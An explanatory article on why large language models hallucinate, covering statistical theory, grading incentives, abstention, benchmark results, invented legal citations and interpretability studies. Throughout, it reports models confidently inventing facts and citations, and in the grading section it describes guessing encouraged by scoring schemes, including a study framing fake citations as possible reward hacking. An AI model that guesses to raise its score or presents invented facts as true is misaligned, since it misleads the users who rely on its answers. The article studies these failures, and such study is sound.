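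Confabulation is a narrower term. Doctors use it when patients with memory damage fill the gaps with invented memories. In AI research, as *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains, it means an answer that the model lacks the knowledge to support and that may change if the question is repeated. Kalai's three birthdays are an example. A myth from the training data would probably come out the same each time, so asking twice is much more likely to expose a confabulation than a myth.

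### Is it bullshit?

Some philosophers think "hallucination" is the wrong word. Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* distinguishes bullshit from lying. In a passage reprinted in the Language Log post *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt writes that a liar misrepresents the facts or his beliefs about them, while a bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to. For example, a student who hasn't done the reading but wants to sound as if he has doesn't much care whether his remarks are true.

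Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, applied this idea to ChatGPT in 2024. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An utterance is bullshit if whoever produces it is indifferent to whether it is true.
2. If ChatGPT has no intentions, then it doesn't intend to tell the truth.
3. If it does have intentions, they come from its design, and its designers made it to produce convincing text, not true text.
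4. Either way, ChatGPT is indifferent to the truth, so its output is bullshit.

They call this "soft" bullshit. "Hard" bullshit also requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is doing. They suggest, more cautiously, that ChatGPT may produce the hard kind too, because its function is to sound like a person with something to say.

*When the Wrong AI Gets Called “Bullshit”* objects that indifference, in Frankfurt's sense, requires a speaker who can know things and care about them, so applying his concept to a language model is a category error. Hicks and his co-authors anticipate part of this objection. They agree that a rock isn't a bullshitter, even though it cares about nothing, but reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces what look like assertions.

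Their premise about design is easier to dispute. To explain how software could have intentions, they argue that training, like natural selection, gives a system a function, and that ChatGPT's function is to imitate people. But reasoning models are trained in a way that selects for correct answers, so by the same reasoning such a model has the function of answering correctly.

The argument applies to everything a chatbot writes. If a philosopher uploads a draft and the chatbot finds a real flaw in it, its report is still bullshit by this argument. Hicks and his co-authors accept this, since they hold that the system is bullshitting even when it is right. But then the philosopher can't use the label to decide which criticisms to act on.

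*Large language models and their big bullshit potential* describes the core idea as models producing statements without distinguishing true from false, or even being able to. Researchers can test this, unlike a claim about whether models care about the truth. The study by Steyvers and colleagues provides evidence against the stronger claim, that models can't distinguish true from false, because the models' internal probabilities helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

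### Judging an answer and producing one

False statements in the training data are an obvious cause of hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues show that a base model would still make errors even if every training text were true. They show this by comparing the task of producing valid text with the task of recognising it.

Let $\mathcal V$ be the set of plausible statements that are valid and $\mathcal E$ the set of plausible statements that are errors. The training data come from a probability distribution $p$ that gives errors no probability at all. The base model is another distribution, $\hat p$, and its error rate is the total probability it gives to errors:

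$$\mathrm{err}=\hat p(\mathcal E)$$

In the recognition task, which Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid, an examiner tosses a coin. On heads, the examiner draws a statement from the training distribution, so it is valid. On tails, the examiner picks one of the errors at random. The test-taker sees only the statement and has to say whether it is valid.

Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The rule is to answer "valid" if that probability is above $1/|\mathcal E|$, where $|\mathcal E|$ is the number of possible errors, and "error" otherwise. If $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of test items the model gets wrong in this way, then

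$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\delta$$

A model that can't recognise valid statements must therefore produce errors, unless one of the two subtracted terms is large.

The term $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$ allows for lucky guesses. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the term is about 0.005. For a yes-or-no question with one right and one wrong answer, the term is 1, and this bound no longer rules anything out.

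The last term, $\delta$, measures a weak form of miscalibration. For all the statements to which the model gives a probability above the threshold, $\delta$ is the difference between their combined share of the model's output and their combined share of the training distribution.

Three imaginary models illustrate how the terms relate. Each has to give one person's birthday, which the training distribution always includes.

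| Model | $2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ | $\delta$ | Lowest possible error rate by the formula | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates | 1 | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Always answers "I don't know" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always gives the right date | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model that spreads its probability evenly gives each date 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364. It therefore rejects every date in the recognition test, including the right one, and gets half the items wrong. The model that always abstains does just as badly on the test, but it makes no errors because its output looks nothing like the training data. A model can avoid errors by knowing the answer or by being miscalibrated.

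The proof treats statements above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the test-taker is wrong only when it accepts an error as valid. The examiner presents each such error with probability $1/(2|\mathcal E|)$, but the model produces each with probability greater than $1/|\mathcal E|$, over twice as often.

Below the threshold, the mistakes are valid statements that the test-taker rejects. Doubling their share of the test gives their share of the training distribution. The model gives statements below the threshold the same total probability as the training distribution does, to within $\delta$. Only a little of that probability, at most $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$, can go to valid statements, because there are at most $|\mathcal V|$ of them and each gets no more than $1/|\mathcal E|$. The rest goes to errors.

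Pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small. Suppose the statements above the threshold make up 70% of the training text but only 60% of the model's output. Raising all their probabilities by the same factor would then lower the model's prediction error, and training keeps making such improvements until none are left. The same training stops a base model from always abstaining.

### A floor for birthdays

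A model can learn grammar from examples because grammar follows patterns, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues estimate the model's error rate from the share of training facts that appear exactly once.

A model might be trained on 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, 200 of which concern someone who appears only once. If one statement is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't mention the person it concerns. A new statement is in nearly the same position as the removed one, so it has about a 20% chance of concerning someone the model has never encountered. Alan Turing devised this way of estimating how much a sample has missed.

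If 20% of birthday facts appear just once in the training data, a base model should be wrong about at least roughly 20% of birthdays. The model may have memorised the dates that appear once. The errors come from birthdays that never appear, and the share of facts that appear once indicates how many of those there are.

The full theorem subtracts three small terms from the share $\mathrm{sr}$ of facts seen once. With $N$ training examples, and with a probability of at least 99%,

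$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;\mathrm{sr}-\frac{2}{364}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

With 100 million examples and $\mathrm{sr}=0.20$, the floor is about 18%, minus any miscalibration. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get close to this floor, so the true minimum for calibrated models isn't much higher.

The result holds even if the training data contains many statements such as "I don't know her birthday". A calibrated base model abstains about as often as the people who wrote the text did, but those people were reporting gaps in their own knowledge, which aren't the same as the gaps in the model's.

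The floor does not apply to facts that appear many times, such as the capitals of countries, and base models rarely get those wrong. It also does not explain why models often invent references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work published in Nature, that most publications appear in many places, including CVs, journal websites and other papers' reference lists. Few references should therefore appear only once. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models invent them because they are poorly suited to the task, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

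Letter-counting is another case of poor fit. In ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has only one. The model receives the word as a few tokens rather than eight letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 gets the count right by first spelling the word out. So some hallucinations come from the way a model handles information it already has, rather than from missing facts.

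### Why post-training doesn't remove them

The theorem applies to any model, but only pretraining gives a reason to expect $\delta$ to be small. Developers could use post-training to teach a model to abstain when it is unsure, though this would make it less calibrated in this sense. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages abstaining.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model's best answer has a probability $q$ of being right, answering earns $q$ points on average and abstaining earns none, so a guess never scores less than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

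Their remedy is an old one from school exams, which is to take points off for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, the average score for answering is

$$q-(1-q)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $q$ is greater than $t$. For $t=0.75$, the penalty for a wrong answer is three points. A model that is 90% sure gains 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points on average by answering. At 75% it breaks even, and at 60% it would lose 0.6 points on average, so it should abstain.

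Kalai and colleagues also want the question to include the penalty, which they call an open rubric. A model could then guess freely in a quiz and be careful where mistakes have serious consequences. They tried this on GPT-5 and three other models from 2025 with 4,326 factual questions. They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers conflict.

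Without a stated penalty, the check cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14% of the questions. But it also cut right answers from 49% to 42%, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of one point, the check raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30, and it helped the other three models too.

The same experiment shows that stating the penalty for a wrong answer isn't enough. When the penalty was three or nine points and the models didn't use the check, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question. Either they badly overestimated their chances of being right, or they didn't act on their estimates.

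It is easy to prove that guessing raises scores on these tests, but harder to show that this is why models guess. Developers can reward abstention in training whatever the public tests measure, and some do. OpenAI's guidelines for its models rank abstaining above giving a wrong answer, and its GPT-5-mini abstains much more often than the earlier o4-mini. Grading may slow this work by making models that abstain look worse, but it doesn't prevent it.

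Research from 2026 has built on the theory more than challenged it. *Innovation* (2026) separates two claims in an earlier version: that a calibrated model must hallucinate if it has missed enough facts, and that its error rate will roughly match the share of facts it has missed. It strengthens the first claim and proves new lower limits on the error rate. *I-CALM* (2026) tries to encourage a model to abstain without retraining it.

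*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that the theory includes two possible causes of invented citations but doesn't measure them separately. The model may be unable to retrieve the real citation, or training may have rewarded it for always answering. The study therefore compares questions about obscure things that exist with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to retrieve an answer in both cases, but the honest response is different.

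### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli argue that no language model can be free of hallucinations, using a method that Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List every possible model as $h_0,h_1,h_2,\dots$ and every possible question as $s_0,s_1,s_2,\dots$ Then invent a world in which the correct answer $f(s_i)$ to each question differs from the answer that the model with the same number gives:

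$$f(s_i)\neq h_i(s_i)\quad\text{for every } i$$

In this world, the correct answer to each question differs from the answer given by the model with the same number. If model 0 answers question 0 with "yes", the correct answer is "no". Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question. A small change makes every model wrong infinitely often. The correct answer to each question can differ from the answers of all models numbered up to and including that question's number, so that model 5, for example, is wrong about question 5 and every later one.

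The proof is valid, but it relies on a made-up world designed only to contradict the models. Nobody has shown that the same holds for ordinary questions about birthdays or bridges. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, add that infinitely many errors can still be extremely rare. A model that failed on every question longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many questions, but people almost never ask questions that long. The paper also proves that enough good training data can make the probability of an error as small as one likes. That answers the claim about inevitability, but it helps little with facts such as birthdays, since nobody can collect data on every fact that people might ask about.

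In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) use the halting problem, which doesn't depend on an invented world. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Any model that always answers "yes" or "no" will therefore be wrong for infinitely many programs. But this result assumes that the model has to choose one of the two answers.

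Kalai and colleagues respond to such arguments by saying that a model can abstain. They describe a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers what it can look up or compute and says "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. In *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, OpenAI writes that hallucinations are not inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain." Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli had already conceded that a model which never answers never hallucinates, and that their main theorem doesn't apply to models that can consult outside sources.

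Bowen Xu agrees that "I don't know" isn't a wrong answer, but thinks abstaining has a drawback. A system given that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself should be able to work out 1 × 2, even if it was never given the answer. People want models to go beyond what they have memorised, and any system that does so will sometimes be wrong.

Kalai and colleagues have refuted the claim that every language model must hallucinate, but their counterexample is a database, which is a poor guide to what a useful model can do. Suppose a model judges its chances perfectly and answers only when it is more than 90% sure. Up to a tenth of its answers may still be wrong. Raising the threshold to 99% would reduce the errors to at most one answer in a hundred, but it would also discard every correct answer that the model was only 95% sure of. Developers therefore have to decide how many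 correct answers to give up to avoid hallucination.

### When a familiar name switches off a refusal

A model that abstains needs some internal way to distinguish questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described part of such a mechanism in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found a group of internal features that are active by default and push the model to decline a question. When the model recognises a name, other features suppress this group and let the model answer.

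The model answered basketball when researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer when they asked about Michael Batkin, a name they had made up. When they switched on the model's features for familiar names, it answered that Batkin plays chess.

The mechanism can also fail without any interference. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. They suggest that his name was familiar enough to switch off the refusal, although the model couldn't recall any of his papers. Recognising a name is a reasonable sign that a model has some information about the person, but it doesn't guarantee that the model has the particular fact requested.

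The statistical theory predicts how often a base model will be wrong about birthdays, while the Anthropic study suggests which questions a post-trained model will get wrong. Questions about people the model has never encountered should be fairly safe, because it still refuses by default. The riskiest questions should be those about people and subjects it has encountered often enough to recognise but not to know well. The study examined only one model closely, so other models may work differently.

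### Lack of understanding or poor handling of uncertainty?

Inventing a birthday isn't good evidence that a model doesn't understand birthdays. Understanding what a birthday is doesn't help anyone guess a stranger's, and DeepSeek-V3's answers were all real dates in the requested format. An answer of 30 February would have suggested that it didn't understand the calendar. Its mistake was to answer at all, when the researchers had told it to answer only if it knew.

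Someone who agrees with Hicks and his co-authors could reply that this is what a lack of understanding looks like, because part of understanding a factual question is realising that a made-up answer is no use to the person asking. But people also make up answers to questions they understand. A student who bluffs in an exam understands the question, but makes something up because a blank space earns no marks.

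Models also fail to use information they have about their own uncertainty. GPT-5's wrong answers fell by two thirds when it compared two of its own attempts, without any new facts. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, meaning that the probability it assigned to an answer closely matched how often such answers were right. It was less well calibrated afterwards, apparently because of the training. For isolated facts, then, poor handling of uncertainty is the better explanation.

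Missing knowledge is a weaker explanation for hallucinations that contradict the prompt. A model that gets the year wrong when summarising an article had the right year in its prompt, so it wasn't missing the information. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letters in a word that was in the question. The way the model splits text into tokens explains that mistake, but it wouldn't explain a summary that reversed who had sued whom. Mistakes like that reversal are better evidence of whether a model understands a text than any number of invented birthdays.

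## How often models hallucinate, in tests and in use

On a test of factual knowledge in late 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly. Those errors made up about 24% of the answers it gave and 69% of the questions it failed to get right. Any of these figures could truthfully be called its hallucination rate, so a rate means little unless readers know what it is a share of.

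### The AA-Omniscience test

AA-Omniscience is a test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its original set of 6,000 questions covers 42 topics in areas such as law, health, business and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The researchers wanted to test precise facts that only an expert would know. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed the ambiguous ones. For example, it removed a question about how much copper a certain mine would produce at full capacity if copper cost 70 cents a pound.

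Models answer from memory, without search or other tools. They are instructed to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than a wrong answer. Another model then grades each reply. On a question that requires the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, in million Btu per short ton, "24.8" is graded correct, "25" partially correct and "28.0" incorrect. A reply that the model would need to check a source counts as abstaining.

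If $c$ is the number of correct answers, $p$ partially correct, $i$ incorrect and $a$ abstentions, the three measures are

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{c}{c+p+i+a}\qquad\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

$$\text{net score}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

Accuracy measures how much the model knows. The hallucination rate excludes the questions the model got right and measures how often it answered the rest wrongly. The net score runs from −100 to 100 and is zero when right and wrong answers are equally common. It resembles the marking scheme Kalai and colleagues recommend, with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer.

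### Two models with opposite habits

Artificial Analysis revised the test in October 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy, so the scores aren't comparable with earlier ones.

On 1 November, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, with 68% of questions answered correctly and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model got 22% wrong and abstained or was partially correct on the other 10%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get fully right, is therefore 22 out of 32, or 69%.

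Gemini 4 Carbon, on its "high" setting, had the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of only 11%. Its accuracy follows from those two numbers. If $c$ is now the percentage it got right, then

$$c-0.11\,(100-c)=54,\qquad\text{so}\quad c=\frac{65}{1.11}\approx 58.6$$

| Rounded figures | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right, per 100 questions | 68 | 59 |
| Wrong, per 100 questions | 22 | 5 |
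| Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | 24% | 7% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions it didn't get right | 69% | 11% |

Gemini gave fewer correct answers than Fable but also far fewer wrong ones, because it was much better at abstaining. Which model is more useful depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses $k$ points, Fable scores about $68-22k$ and Gemini about $59-5k$. Fable scores higher only when $k$ is less than a little over half, meaning that a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right one does good. Fable might therefore suit someone looking for leads to check, but not a pharmacist looking up a dose.

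The hallucination rate is a poor way to rank models by itself, because a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have a rate of zero. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on the list, 4%, but its net score wasn't among the top three, so it must have got fewer than half the questions right. In September, on the original questions, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed a rate of 1% for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

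A higher hallucination rate doesn't always mean more false statements. In 2025 Claude Haiku 4.5 got 16% of the original questions right and had a hallucination rate of 26%, or 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. Fable 5.1 later got 67% right and had a rate of 73%, or 24 wrong answers per 100. Fable's rate was nearly three times as high for almost the same number of wrong answers because the rate is a share of the questions a model didn't get right, and Fable had far fewer of those, which were presumably also harder.

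None of these figures estimates how often a chatbot is wrong in everyday use. Most people don't ask questions as obscure as the heating value of coal coke, and many chatbots would search for the answer.

### When the answer is in the document

Knowing more facts does less to prevent hallucination when the user supplies the document. The software company Vectara tests this by giving models unpublished articles to summarise and checking whether the articles support the summaries. In late 2025 it introduced a harder version, with longer articles from fields such as law and medicine. Unsupported material appeared in 13.6% of Gemini 3 Pro's summaries and in more than 10% of those by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. The rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a much smaller and cheaper model, was 3.3%.

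This odd ranking may arise partly because models with more knowledge have more to add, and even true additions count against them. Length could also matter, because the rate is the share of summaries with at least one unsupported detail. If every sentence has the same 1% chance of containing such a detail, about 5% of five-sentence summaries will fail, compared with 14% of fifteen-sentence ones.

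*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of tests from Google, separately scores answers from memory, from search and from a supplied document. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 76% from memory, 84% with search and 69% on documents, which shows that a good score for remembering facts doesn't guarantee a good score for sticking to a text. The lower document score doesn't mean that having the document made the model worse, since each test has its own questions and the document test also fails replies that don't properly address the request.

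### How far search helps

*HalluHard* (Fan et al., 2026) measured the effect of search by asking models the same questions with and without it. It started from 950 difficult questions about court cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. For each one, a second model playing the user asked two follow-up questions, so that early mistakes could affect later replies. The models had to cite sources, which an automated judge looked up and read in full, including PDFs.

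The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of about 60% without search and about 30% with it, the best result in the study. GPT-5.2 Thinking had a rate of 38.2% with search. Both models are about a year old, and the researchers chose hard questions, so the halving of Claude's rate is more informative than the rates themselves.

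Search is good at preventing a model from citing sources that don't exist, but less good at preventing it from misreporting what real sources say. Misreporting remained common in HalluHard, and it is harder for a reader to catch. Anyone can find out in a minute that a court case is invented, but they have to read a real case to find out that it decided something else.

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that specialised legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, even though they retrieve documents before answering. The denominator matters here also, because those percentages count incomplete answers. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of queries, but Lexis+ AI answered 65% of queries accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. Among complete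 answers, about a fifth of those from Lexis+ AI contained a hallucination, compared with more than two fifths of those from Ask Practical Law AI.

### Invented cases in court

The best-known hallucinations outside a test appeared in *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. In 2023 the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that don't exist, among them "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines". When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned these citations, the passenger's lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

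Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, collects such cases in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It had 206 cases in July 2025, according to MPR News (2025), and 1,455 by 17 May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal-technology company Vaquill. The database grew by about four cases a day up to May and about five a day after that.

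A case normally enters the database only after somebody notices the invented material, a court finds or implies that a party relied on it, and Charlotin hears about the decision. He told NPR that he suspected there were "many, many, many more". Nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI, so the number of cases can't be turned into a rate. The database also counts cases rather than individual inventions, so *Mata* is one entry however many decisions ChatGPT made up for it.

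The growth in cases doesn't show that models are getting worse. Cases could rise even if models invented fewer citations, because more people may be using AI to write filings, and judges and opposing lawyers have learned to look for fake citations. Each case also required someone to sign the filing without looking up the decisions it cited.

### Answers about the news

In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC coordinated a study in which 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about current events. Journalists assessed about 3,000 replies for accuracy, sourcing, context and whether they separated opinion from fact, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of the replies. Some replies still named Francis as pope weeks after he had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him.

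The most common problem behind the 45% was sourcing, such as a missing or misleading attribution, which affected 31% of replies. A reply could be entirely true and still fail for crediting the wrong broadcaster, so the 45% is not an error rate, although news reports often treated it as one. Only 20% of replies had major problems with accuracy, and those included outdated information as well as invented details. Gemini raised the overall figure, with significant problems in 76% of its replies, mostly because of sourcing.

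Even the 20% figure isn't a rate for ordinary use, because journalists chose the questions and nobody sampled what people actually ask. The questions were often about fast-moving stories, where an assistant is likely to be out of date. The study also tested free versions from mid-2025. It is good evidence that these assistants were unreliable for news at the time, and better evidence than a collection of screenshots of bad answers, because the journalists graded the good answers too.

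### Invented references in science

Researchers have counted fake references both in what models write and in what scientists publish. In 2023 William Walters and Esther Isabelle Wilder had ChatGPT write short papers on 42 topics and looked up all 636 references. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references were to works that don't exist, compared with 18% of GPT-4's. These rates have a clear denominator, but they come from old models working without search.

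Counts from published papers are much lower. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Its software flagged references that it couldn't match to a real publication, and people then checked them. The company confirmed 100 invented references in 51 papers, or about 1% of the papers scanned. If the papers averaged 40 references each, those 100 amount to about one reference in 1,900.

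Neither figure measures how often a model invents a reference. Most of the references probably came from the authors' own reading or from a database, and authors who used a chatbot could remove the fakes before submitting. The software may also have missed inventions that closely resemble a real title, and some of the mistakes it flagged could have been human. The scan does show that at least 51 sets of authors didn't check their references properly and that the reviewers didn't catch the errors.

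### Knowing more and guessing less

Tests are better evidence of progress than court cases and published papers, which depend heavily on who uses a model and who checks its work. When Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, only three of 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.1 came first with a net score of 4.8, getting 36% of questions right and about 31% wrong. GPT-5 got 39% right but about 49% wrong. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached a net score of 44 on the same questions.

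Part of this rise may come from how Jackson and colleagues selected the questions. They tried them out on the models of the time to make sure they were hard enough, which put those models at a disadvantage compared with later ones. Artificial Analysis had also published 600 of the questions, so newer models may have trained on them. But those were a tenth of the test, so even a model that went from getting them all wrong to all right would have gained only 20 points, about half the rise.

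A model's net score can rise because it answers more questions correctly or because it guesses less. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed Gemini 3 Pro with 56% accuracy and a net score of 16, and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 55% and 33. Accuracy barely changed, but wrong answers fell from about 40 per 100 questions to about 22.

Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Anthropic's update from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 raised accuracy from 65.4% to 67.2% but also raised the hallucination rate from 63.6% to 72.6%. The model gave about two more right answers and about two more wrong ones per 100 questions, so its net score did not change. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in both measures. Its accuracy was 4 points higher, and its hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51% (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026).

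General ability doesn't reliably predict this kind of restraint. At the test's launch, Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than Kimi K2 Thinking, a newer reasoning model that did better on most other tests. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that larger models generally knew more but weren't always more reliable. This fits the explanation that models guess partly because training and grading reward guessing, since adding facts to a model doesn't change that incentive.

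Better abstention also makes the answers a model does give more reliable. When Claude Opus 4.1 gave an answer that was clearly right or wrong, it was right about 54% of the time. By the same measure, Gemini 4 Carbon was right about 93% of the time a year later, on a harder set of questions. A confident sentence from Gemini is much stronger evidence on such questions, even if it reads exactly like one from Opus, because Gemini declines most of the questions it would otherwise get wrong.

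## Evidence from inside the models

Tests like AA-Omniscience measure how often a model's answers are right, but they show little about how it arrives at them. A model could give the same answers to many questions about a city whether it used something like a map or remembered phrases. To tell which it uses, researchers examine the numbers that the network computes on the way to its output. Many are looking for a world model, an internal representation of the state of some part of the world and how it changes, which the system uses to produce its output.

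Psychologists had the idea of an internal world model long before language models existed. *Agentic Large Language Models* traces it to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads and use it to try out actions before taking them. In 1948 Edward Tolman showed that rats that had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked, which is hard to explain if they had only memorised a series of turns. Researchers dispute whether language models have anything similar. Yann LeCun holds that systems that only predict the next token lack world models in principle.

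Part of the dispute is about how much the term requires. Researchers use it for claims of three different strengths, each with its own test:

| Claim about a network | Test |
|---|---|
| Its internal states contain the information | Probing: train a small program to read the information from those states |
| It uses the information | Intervention: alter the states and see whether the output changes to match |
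| The information forms a coherent structure that supports new tasks | Transfer: set a new task that depends on the same facts |

Evidence that a model encodes information is not evidence that the model uses it. Even a model that does use the information may be unable to apply it when circumstances change.

### Reading a board from a list of moves

The best-known positive evidence comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. A square's colour can change many times after someone plays there, so a list of moves doesn't directly show the current position.

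In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games of random legal play. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. It received no rules and no information about the board's layout. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves. That copy still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

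They then used probes to look for the board. A linear probe takes the list of numbers $x$ that the network has computed at some layer and works out a weighted sum for each of three answers, black, white and empty:

$$p(x)=\mathrm{softmax}(Wx)$$

The softmax function turns the three sums into probabilities. Training adjusts only the weights $W$ and leaves the network alone. A nonlinear probe adds a small layer of its own before the sums. The lowest error rates at any layer were:

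| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network is a control, because a powerful enough probe could compute the board from traces of the moves in any network, trained or not. The nonlinear probe failed on the untrained network, so most of its success on the trained one came from what the network had learned.

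The linear probes had high error rates because they were trained to identify each disc's colour. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the network represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, not as black or white. This encoding is sensible because the rules are the same for both players. But the same internal pattern then means "black" on one turn and "white" on the next, so a linear probe for colour fails, while one for "mine" and "yours" works well. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that information is missing, since the researchers may have looked for it in the wrong form.

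*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the experiment to seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

### Editing the board

Probing alone can't establish that Othello-GPT uses the board, so Li and colleagues changed it. They chose a square and calculated how to alter the network's internal numbers so that the probe would report a different disc there:

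$$x'=x-\alpha\,\frac{\partial\,\mathcal L(p(x),B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $B'$ is the altered board, $\mathcal L$ measures how far the probe's reading is from it, and $\alpha$ is the step size. An edit at a single layer didn't last because the next layer restored the original disc, so the researchers repeated the edit at each later layer.

The network's predictions then matched the edited board. If it had not been using this information, it would have kept predicting moves for the original board. The researchers counted the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed. Measured against the edited board, the average number of mistakes fell from 2.68 before the edit to 0.12 after it. The edit worked just as well on boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have memorized the legal moves for those boards, because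 they never occur in a game.

The Othello result is strong evidence that predicting the next token can produce a representation of a small world that the network uses. It counts against any general argument that such training can't do this, including the stochastic parrots paper's reason for denying that language models have a model of the world. But it doesn't show that a chatbot has a model of the actual world, because Othello has only 64 squares and a few exact rules, and this network saw only Othello games, millions of them.

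### Planning a rhyme

Large language models are much harder to examine because a single unit in the network often has many unrelated roles. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) addressed this by building a replacement model that approximates Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku using 30 million "features", many of which respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". They traced which features influenced which others, then tested the resulting hypotheses by altering the original model.

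Claude completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When researchers traced how it did this, they found some direct influence from Dallas to Austin, but also a route through features for Texas. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore used the state as an intermediate step, even though the state never appeared in the output, rather than relying only on a memorised association between Dallas and Austin.

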